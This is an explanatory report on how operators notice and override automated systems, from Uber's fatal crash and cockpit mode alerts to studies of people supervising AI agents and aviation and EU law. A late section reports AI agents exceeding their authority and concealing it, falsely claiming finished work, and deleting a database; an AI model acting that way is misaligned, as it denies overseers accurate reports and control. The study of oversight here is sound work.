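The system detected the pedestrian in good time but did not correctly predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, and with it the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

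Uber called the one-second delay *action suppression*. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or changing the braking very suddenly. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. After the delay, the system braked if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake hard just to reduce the severity of the impact.

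The company had introduced the delay because it feared that the car would manoeuvre violently in response to hazards that did not exist. The concern was reasonable, because 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode were collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and needless hard braking could cause more of these. But this was a reason to delay only the braking. The system also delayed the alert, although a false alert would only have taken some of the operator's attention.

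Even so, an alert at the start of action suppression would probably have come too late for the operator to stop the car before it hit the pedestrian. At the braking rate that Tempe police estimated for the car on that road, it then needed about 21 metres to stop, and the pedestrian was about 22 metres away. The operator would have had roughly a tenth of a second to react. Braking a little later could still have reduced the force of the impact.

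Volvo's own collision warning might have done better. In Volvo's simulations, it sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian about 50 metres away, and an operator who braked fully within about 1.4 seconds would have stopped short of her. Uber's test cars switched off both this warning and Volvo's automatic brakes in autonomous mode. Both companies considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

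This operator might not have reacted within 1.4 seconds. When the system alerted her about 19 minutes earlier that it was disengaging, she took control three seconds later. That at least shows that she responded to announcements, and she might have reacted faster to a collision warning. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, its automatic brakes alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

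The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator being distracted by her phone, and that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid it or reduce its force. It also criticized Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber knew that it was asking someone to watch for rare failures for hours, and in late 2017 it had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. These facts weaken the objection that an attentive operator wouldn't have needed an announcement.

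The operator knew the system well, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of it as a factor. But she did not know what the car was doing at that moment, including that it was not braking. When an agent decides not to take an action its operator may be counting on, it has as much reason to announce that decision as any other.

Uber later removed action suppression and kept Volvo's warning and brakes on in autonomous mode. It also put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false detections, but its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph, down from 45, so this does not show that its original concern was mistaken.

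### Vibrations and lights at the edge of vision

Pilots often miss mode changes because the only sign is a small label that they have to look at directly. Sarter and her colleagues tested two other ways to announce a change, by touch and through peripheral vision.

In the touch experiment, which Sklar and Sarter published in 1999, 21 flight instructors flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed mode without a command. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), a third had the usual visual display, a third wore a device that vibrated on the wrist, and a third had both. Those with only the display noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The pilots with vibrating devices responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about one second faster.

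The difference was greatest when pilots were busiest. Sarter reports that vibration gave almost perfect detection while pilots were managing the automation, their hardest task, and did not make them worse at flying or at spotting other aircraft. But they sometimes missed a vibration when they were working the controls with the arm that received it. In a real cockpit, the aircraft's own vibration might also mask the signal.

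Nikolic and Sarter published a similar experiment on peripheral vision in 2001. They compared the standard mode display with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Pilots with either new display noticed more changes than those with the standard one, and responded faster. They still missed a considerable number, and vibration was more effective. In a follow-up study, people were much worse at noticing a light when it appeared against a moving background of similar colours, as it usually would in a modern cockpit.

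A vibration or a light can also carry a little information about the change. In these experiments, vibrations on the inner and outer wrist stood for different mode changes, and so did lights of different colours. Pilots confused seven of 168 changes signalled by touch and one of 576 signalled by light. Those error rates are low, but pilots had only two possible messages to tell apart. The results don't show that a pilot could learn 25, one for each mode of a typical airliner.

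Both experiments probably overstate how well the cues would work in service. The instructors knew that detecting mode changes was part of their task, and changes were frequent, so their test was easier than noticing an unexpected vibration on an uneventful flight. Pilots in Boeing's research missed mode changes about twice as often as the instructors who had only a visual display. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, which combined 35 simulator studies of rare events, found that how often pilots missed an event depended heavily on whether they expected it and where it occurred.

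Noticing a mode change is only the first step of an override. Sarter's experiments measured whether pilots detected a change and recognized its type, but a pilot who does both may still press the wrong button.

In *Peripheral Airspeed Indication for Manual Approach*, Caron, van Paassen and colleagues (2025) investigated a low-cost peripheral display that would show pilots they were drifting from the right speed while they looked outside at the runway. The study concerns flying by hand, but a designer could also use peripheral vision to show that an agent is active.

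### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

An announcement in words can describe what the agent is doing, why, or both. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested these options on 64 university students in a driving simulator with automatic emergency brakes. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing.

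Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running over the edge of the road an average of 2.8 times, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard why. Hearing only the reason made no difference to this measure. Drivers liked the reason-only message best, however, and felt worst about the message that gave both, which went with the safest driving.

Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave everything to the car, including the steering, which the car did not control. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers measured six kinds of driving performance, including collisions and speeding, and the groups differed on only one. The brakes also worked correctly, so the drivers had no need to override them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that announcements can change how people drive than evidence that they help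 people stop an agent.

The timing of an explanation also matters, at least to how people feel about the system. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people ride in a simulated, fully self-driving car that sometimes did something unexpected, such as changing route. On one drive the car explained its action seven seconds beforehand, and on another within a second afterwards. On a third it described the action and asked permission, and on a fourth it gave no explanation.

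People trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. They trusted it no more when it explained afterwards than when it gave no explanation. The timing made no significant difference to their anxiety or mental workload. Each drive had its own set of events, which could account for part of the difference in trust.

None of this measures whether people could override the car. Du and colleagues told participants not to take control, and nobody did. A driver who trusts the car more might be slower to intervene when it makes a mistake. The most popular announcement in Koo and colleagues' experiment was not the one with the safest driving, so a designer who chooses messages by user preference may choose a less safe one.

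For an override, the argument for announcing early is that it gives the operator time to act. Seven seconds is long enough to look up, understand the situation and act, but the Uber operator had 0.2 seconds. An announcement after the action can only help the operator undo it or prevent the next one. Spencer recommends predictive audible alerts that guide the pilot towards a solution. By that standard, even "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" is incomplete, because it doesn't tell the driver what to do.

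### When an announcement is worth the interruption

A designer can weigh these benefits and drawbacks with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unwanted, and *L* the loss it would then cause. An announcement raises the operator's chance of stopping the action in time from *q₀* to *q₁*, but the interruption causes a loss of *c*.

The expected loss is *p* × (1 − *q₀*) × *L* if the agent acts silently, and *p* × (1 − *q₁*) × *L* + *c* if it announces the action. Announcing is better when the second figure is smaller. If *q* stands for the added chance of stopping the action, *q₁* − *q₀*, this simplifies to:

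*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wrong payment reminder costs the furniture repair shop $60 in apologies and lost goodwill, and that nobody can recall it. A wrongly archived message costs $2 in time spent finding it and moving it back. One in ten reminders is a mistake, as is one in ten archived messages. An announcement gives the manager an extra 50% chance of catching a mistake, and each interruption costs $1 of her time.

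| | Sending a reminder (irreversible) | Archiving a message (reversible) |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance that it is unwanted | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *q*, added chance of stopping it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *L*, loss avoided | $60 | $2 |
| *p* × *q* × *L* | $3.00 | $0.10 |
| *c*, cost of the interruption | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Decision | Announce | Do not announce |

Mailhand should therefore announce reminders but not archiving. The cost of an interruption should also include needless overrides. If the manager wrongly cancels one good reminder for every ten announcements, and each cancellation costs the shop $2 through a late payment, then *c* rises by 20 cents and reminders are still worth announcing.

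The result changes when announcements become frequent. Mailhand's limit on reminders went up from five a day to 20. With five announcements a day, the manager checks each one properly and *q* is 0.5. With 20, she starts dismissing them without reading, and *q* might fall to 0.1. Each announcement is then worth 60 cents but still costs $1. Five announcements a day would save the shop a net $10, while 20 would cost it a net $8.

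Mailhand could instead announce only the reminders most likely to be wrong, such as those to customers who have emailed about a payment in the past week. Suppose these are five of the 20 reminders and contain three-quarters of the mistakes. Their *p* is 0.3, and if the manager goes back to reading each announcement, *q* returns to 0.5. The five announcements then save $45 and cost $5. The value of an announcement therefore depends on how many others the operator receives, so a designer who tests each type separately could approve them all and still produce a system whose announcements people ignore.

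The hardest number to obtain is *p*. An agent's own estimate is least reliable when its action is bad, because the error that causes the action can also make it look correct. Uber's system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an announcement triggered by that prediction could not have come earlier. MCAS relied on a false sensor reading, which made its commands look necessary. A better estimate of *p* would come from how often that type of action has gone wrong before, or from an independent check such as a second sensor.

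A high *L* can justify an announcement even when *q* is tiny. An alert at the start of Uber's action suppression would have been worth a moment of the operator's attention if it had any chance of making the impact less severe. But the calculation only compares announcing with staying silent. If an operator has a tenth of a second to prevent a death, an alert may well be better than silence, but the car should not be relying on the operator at all.

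### Asking first, announcing or only logging

An agent can also ask for permission before it acts, or record what it did. These options roughly match levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale: asking for permission is level 5, announcing an action and allowing time to object is level 6, and keeping a log that the operator has to open is level 8.

| | Ask first | Announce | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
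| If the operator misses the message | The action does not happen | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Cost when the action was fine | An interruption and a delay | An interruption | Almost none |
| Works best when | The action is rare, costly to reverse and can wait | The operator has time to stop it | Someone can undo it cheaply and will find out in time |
| Works badly when | The decision is needed within seconds, or requests are so frequent that people approve them by habit | Other announcements compete with it | Nobody reads the log before the damage is permanent |

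Asking permission has a large advantage because the agent doesn't act if the operator isn't paying attention. But waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. A car that waits for permission to brake may hit something before the driver answers, and an office agent that waits for approval may miss a deadline while the manager is at lunch.

People don't necessarily welcome the extra control. Participants in Du and colleagues' experiment reported trusting the car less, and thought it less intelligent, when it asked permission than when it explained its actions beforehand. But when they ranked the four drives, they ranked these two about equally. The car in the experiment made sensible decisions, and people might value a veto more after it had proposed something foolish.

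The way an agent interrupts also affects how well people do their other work. Sarter describes research by McFarlane that compared interrupting people immediately, letting them choose when to respond (negotiated interruption), scheduling interruptions in advance, and having another system decide when to interrupt. People responded quickly to immediate interruptions but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing. With negotiated interruptions, they were most accurate on continuous tasks but risked responding too late.

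How an agent announces an intervention should depend on how long the person has to stop it. Mailhand's reminders wait two minutes in the outbox, so an announcement that the manager could leave until later would be useless. Emails that need her approval can wait, so she could review them together at a time she chooses.

Logging is the natural choice for archiving, since the loss is small and an announcement would be more trouble than it saved. But restoring an archived message only helps if the manager does it in time. If a customer writes on Monday to cancel a delivery due on Wednesday, and Mailhand archives the message, the manager can restore it in seconds on Thursday, but the delivery will already have been made.

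## Do people supervising AI agents notice when to step in?

An announcement or a log gives the operator a chance to catch a mistake, but the operator still has to recognize it. This can be hard with AI agents, which often hand over finished work that looks right. People in the coding incidents that Yan collected noticed problems late. Incident reports cannot show how often people miss mistakes, so measuring that takes experiments in which the researchers know where the mistakes are.

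### A defect that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who knew some Python supervise a coding agent through two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that passing did not prove the code was right.

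People readily recognized the visible failures, which came with a comment exposing the problem, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result.

In one silent defect, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

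| How far people got with the silent defects | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

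So most people who missed a defect had made some effort to look for one. The five who produced the evidence and misread it were like the 747-400 pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others, but better programmers did. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%.

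The researchers recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate to see whether any of them indicated good supervision. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not, and gaze and heart rate gave no reliable sign either way. People who fixed a defect spent longer on the task than those who didn't (10.8 minutes on average against 5.8) and went without typing for more of that time (62% against 43%). They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses, but a keyboard log would look much the same if they had been distracted. An employer that judges supervision by counting clicks could therefore reward staff who supervise poorly.

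A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. The fix rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results.

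The 39% success rate doesn't generalize, because success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing program, and one participant admitted checking less because the tasks seemed unimportant. The finding that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a mistake probably generalizes better.

### Reading the agent's trace

Many agents produce a *trace*, a step-by-step record of their actions that often includes their stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people could find mistakes in a trace. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can edit its plan, take over or approve important actions.

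In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. The person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. Participants found the agent's traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

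The researchers then tried three shorter displays of completed work by an agent running on GPT-4o: a flowchart of its steps, a summary with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan for comparing ticket prices and still misread a price. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences in accuracy may not be due entirely to the displays.

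For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged work by an agent running on GPT-5, using the original display for four tasks and the redesigned one for another four. Half the agent's answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported.

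| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the redesigned display, but they did not catch more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

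The green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers prepared the markings by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was false, so the display showed a check mark when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. People may find a false record more convincing when it is displayed more clearly.

### Watching the agent and missing the page

Supervising a web agent also changes what people look at. Tang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) using dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. They built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and tried six agents on them. Four used general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the other two were Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's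 Operator.

Then 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings. They could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent, and letting it play counted as approval. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows that people avoided the manipulation more often in ten, equally often in four and less often in two.

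Much of the success may be due to Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five had the lowest success rates when people were supervising, ranging from 25% (a needless demand to register an account) to 82% (a confusingly worded question). The user is the right person to make these decisions, but a user who has not spotted the trick may approve it.

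Participants tended to follow the agent's path and ignore the rest of the page. One said of the products the agent had not chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and sometimes missing an action as they switched. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent intended therefore left them with less attention for the page.

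Novices also had trouble telling whether an agent was working at all. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 people new to agents used Operator and another agent, Manus, to plan holidays, make slides and budget money. Fourteen ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realize it had failed. Others blamed the website or their own computer's security settings.

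Some users also misunderstood the "Take Over" control. They were supposed to sign in to a slide-making website and hand control back to Operator, but they thought they were being told to make the slides themselves. One complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". These users knew the agent existed and could see its screen, but they did not understand what they had to do for it. Several wanted a pause or stop button. Manus showed plenty of information about its progress, but users had trouble picking out the important steps in the log.

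Every model named in these experiments now has stronger successors, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents make mistakes. The findings about people should stay relevant longer. Better agents may make supervision harder by encouraging the kind of complacency that the NTSB criticized at Uber.

### Approving, interrupting and switching prompts off

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

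A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove fatigue. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

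Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Developers protecting their own code might do better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop over a session, since the stakes were the same at the start.

The number of commands a developer approves can be a misleading measure of how closely they supervise an agent. A developer who approves none, but watches the agent work and interrupts it twice when it goes wrong, supervises it more than one who approves 60 commands in an afternoon without reading them.

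Anthropic found signs of such a shift in its February 2026 study of Claude Code, republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets these changes as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

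That is plausible, but more interruptions do not prove better supervision. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often. They also left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and that figure doesn't show how many of those turns they should have stopped. Watching also works only when the agent is slow enough to interrupt, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was too fast.

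In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found less evidence that people compensate for giving an agent more freedom. Although 57% said they watched the agent and intervened, developers who gave it more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

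People who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a careful code review can miss it. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

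In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48% of surveyed practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% admitted becoming less careful over time, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. These answers are self-reported, and the practitioners' habits may be worse than they think.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested letting people write their own rules in advance as an alternative to constant approvals. The study had 113 participants without a professional software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on an automatic reviewer, and some set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading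 private information.

The rule-writers saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked fewer of the unrequested actions than either of the other groups. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. The rules worked as intended, but the rule-writers approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

### Can the agent's own account be relied on?

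People often supervise an agent by reading what it says it has done. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent may record a click as a success when the website did not respond. Anyone reading only the log would have no reason to check the cart.

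Such mistakes are familiar to people who use agents regularly. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Salerno and colleagues found that 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed.

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions. Tang and colleagues asked Operator for its reasons after each task, and they warn that such explanations may not reflect how the agent made its decisions. A false explanation can sound as reasonable as a true one, and people in the flowchart study often accepted work because it sounded reasonable.

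Some agents have also deliberately misled their users. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to avoid detection or conceal what it had done. In five of those 25, its efforts could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

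The 57% is not an estimate of how often agents deceive people. METR chose the 18 cases from its own evaluations because they seemed interesting, and 21 of the others came from documents that Anthropic published about its models. A company that publishes more about its agents' misbehaviour will account for more of the cases in such a list. The catalogue still shows that an operator cannot treat an agent's report as independent evidence of what the agent did.

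None of the agents in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from their logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported more serious incidents.

### Notices from the software that carries out the actions

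The software that executes an agent's actions should send the notice that the agent is acting, because the agent may fail to send one, misdescribe what it did or deliberately leave something out. That software already handles every command the agent sends to a browser, file system or email account, so it can record each action without relying on the agent's description.

Yan built a program of this kind. It receives each request from an agent before the tool does, then forwards it, blocks it or asks the user, so it could also announce an action before it happens. The same approach would help with subagents, whose work "you can't really perceive", according to one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues. If the software starts the subagents, it can list them.

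Software can also describe an action wrongly. Yan's program used a language model to classify tools by their names and descriptions. When tested on 100 tools it had not seen before, its label for the main action matched the one people gave for 90 of them. A misleading description could cause it to misclassify a tool. Designers can avoid some of these errors if the notice states plain facts, such as the file's name and whether the agent is reading or deleting it.

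An accurate record of a command may not show its result. The software in the pizza example could have recorded every click correctly without showing what was in the cart. To show the cart's contents, it would need to read the cart after the agent had finished. Where the result matters, the notice should come from the system that the agent has changed.

The agent can still supply information that execution software cannot. The software can show that the agent opened the aquarium's price list, but not that the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued seeing such assumptions, and two used them to find errors. The agent's explanation should appear beside the notice, labeled as the agent's, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of what happened.

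People can overlook a notice even when it comes from a trustworthy source. Anthropic's testers saw the text of a dangerous command, and 86% approved it. The software must therefore also interrupt only when the chance of preventing a loss is worth the operator's attention. At the furniture repair shop, it could count the emails in the outbox and show the manager "8 payment reminders waiting, first one leaves in 40 seconds", with the customers' names and a button to hold them all. Mailhand could add its reason for listing each customer as owing money, which the manager could compare with the shop's bank account.

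## What does the law require, and who answers when an override fails?

A notice showing how many payment reminders are waiting would help the furniture repair shop's manager stop them, but Mailhand's supplier would rarely break a law by leaving it out. The most extensive legal requirements are in aviation, where binding US rules cover both the design of cockpit equipment and the disclosure of automatic functions. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but most of its duties relevant to overrides do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The US AI AGENT Act is only a bill, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary.

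### What aircraft makers have to disclose

The basic US standard for cockpit equipment on large aircraft is 14 CFR 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" wherever it matters to operating the aircraft. The design must also enable the crew "to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task". EASA, the European regulator, uses nearly the same words.

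The section may not rule out a hidden trim function, because it covers only equipment intended for the crew's use from their seats. MCAS had no switch or display, so a manufacturer could argue that only the trim switches were equipment for the crew. The section also requires controls and information that make pilots aware of the effects of their own actions, where safety depends on that awareness. It has no similar requirement for the effects of actions the automation takes unprompted, although other rules cover alerts and autopilots.

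After the MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The Act directs the FAA to make manufacturers of large airliners submit details of any system that operates a critical flight control, or changes the aircraft's path or speed, "without being commanded by the flight crew", including what the system is for and how it can fail. Manufacturers must also report any later change that would materially alter what they submitted, as Boeing's increase in MCAS's authority would have done.

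All this information goes to the FAA, not to pilots. A separate clause requires the FAA to ensure that the aircraft's manuals describe how each such system works and what the crew should do if it fails or operates incorrectly. In 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the manual, which would now be unlawful.

A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small by industry standards. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million on every MAX if its pilots needed simulator training. The penalty for individuals may deter more. Anyone with an airline pilot's certificate loses it if they knowingly make a false statement about such a system on a manufacturer's behalf.

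The disclosure duty does not cover supplemental type certificates, the approvals for modifying an existing design, so it might not apply to an automatic function that another company later adds to an airliner. It also would not apply to an automatic function on a small private aircraft.

The FAA proposed detailed rules in its *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) and expected them to cost little, because manufacturers already submitted much of the information. It then issued a notice for manufacturers seeking approval of new designs, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2026). Congress also required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritize them. The U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting* exempts designs submitted for approval before 27 December 2020. Such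 a system would help a crew facing several alarms at once, but the minimum requirements do not include any indication that an automatic function is acting normally.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act covers far more kinds of software, but most of its duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, unlike one that answers a repair shop's email.

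Four articles of the Act matter most for an override. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed three of them. The earlier date in the table applies to the eight listed areas and the later one to products.

| Article | What it requires | Applies from | Embedded agents outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The supplier gives the organisation using the system instructions that cover its abilities, its limitations and how to oversee it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Any that are not high-risk |
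| 14 | The supplier designs the system so that the people overseeing it can understand and monitor it, override its output and stop it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Any that are not high-risk |
| 26 | The organisation assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; an employer tells workers before subjecting them to the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Any that are not high-risk; the notice to workers also leaves out people who only work alongside the system |
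| 50 | The supplier ensures that people dealing directly with an AI know that they are, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 | Any that work only on files, accounts or other software |

Articles 13, 14 and 26 together come close to what an operator needs. The instructions go to the employer rather than the operator, but the employer must then choose someone competent and train them. However, the postponement leaves a long gap before these duties apply, and high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

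Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and that the system then halt in a safe state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that such provisions rarely settle who may stop the system, when they may do so, or what a safe state is. Defining a safe state is a practical problem for software agents. When the repair shop's manager presses Pause, eight wrong reminders are still in the outbox, and it is unclear whether the agent has halted safely.

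Mailhand is not high-risk, so only Article 50 could apply to it. If Mailhand answers a customer's question about opening hours, the customer may be entitled to know that the reply came from an AI. The Act gives the manager nothing that would help her stop Mailhand when it goes wrong, though she is supposed to do so.

Older kinds of automation can fall outside the Act. Its definition of an AI system requires that the software *infer* how to produce its output. MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers, so it would probably not qualify as an AI system, no matter how dangerous it was.

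Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. An operator depends on the company that makes the language model, the company that builds the agent and the organisation that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between these three.

### A US bill and a voluntary framework

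Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It concerns agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that the bill was pending in the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes first.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner released for discussion in June, would let users appoint an agent to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million US customers. Users would have to be able to withdraw that permission easily. The agent could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and could not pass its authority to another company's AI without the user's specific consent. No contract or consent form could waive these duties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection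 agency, would enforce them and count each affected user as a separate violation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes much the same main duties in the version Warner later introduced.

The agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The records would help only a user who knows to ask for them, and they may not be readable. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages in a task to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. The log ran to 7,230 words. A supplier could comply with the duty by handing over such a log without helping the user much.

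The bill's largest gap is in its definition, which covers agents that the user has *expressly authorized* and so would not cover an agent that the user has never heard of. The "Embedded agents" clause in the June draft lets the FTC set special terms for a platform's own agents. But the only purpose it names is to give competing agents equivalent treatment, and it does not require the platform to tell anyone that its agent is there.

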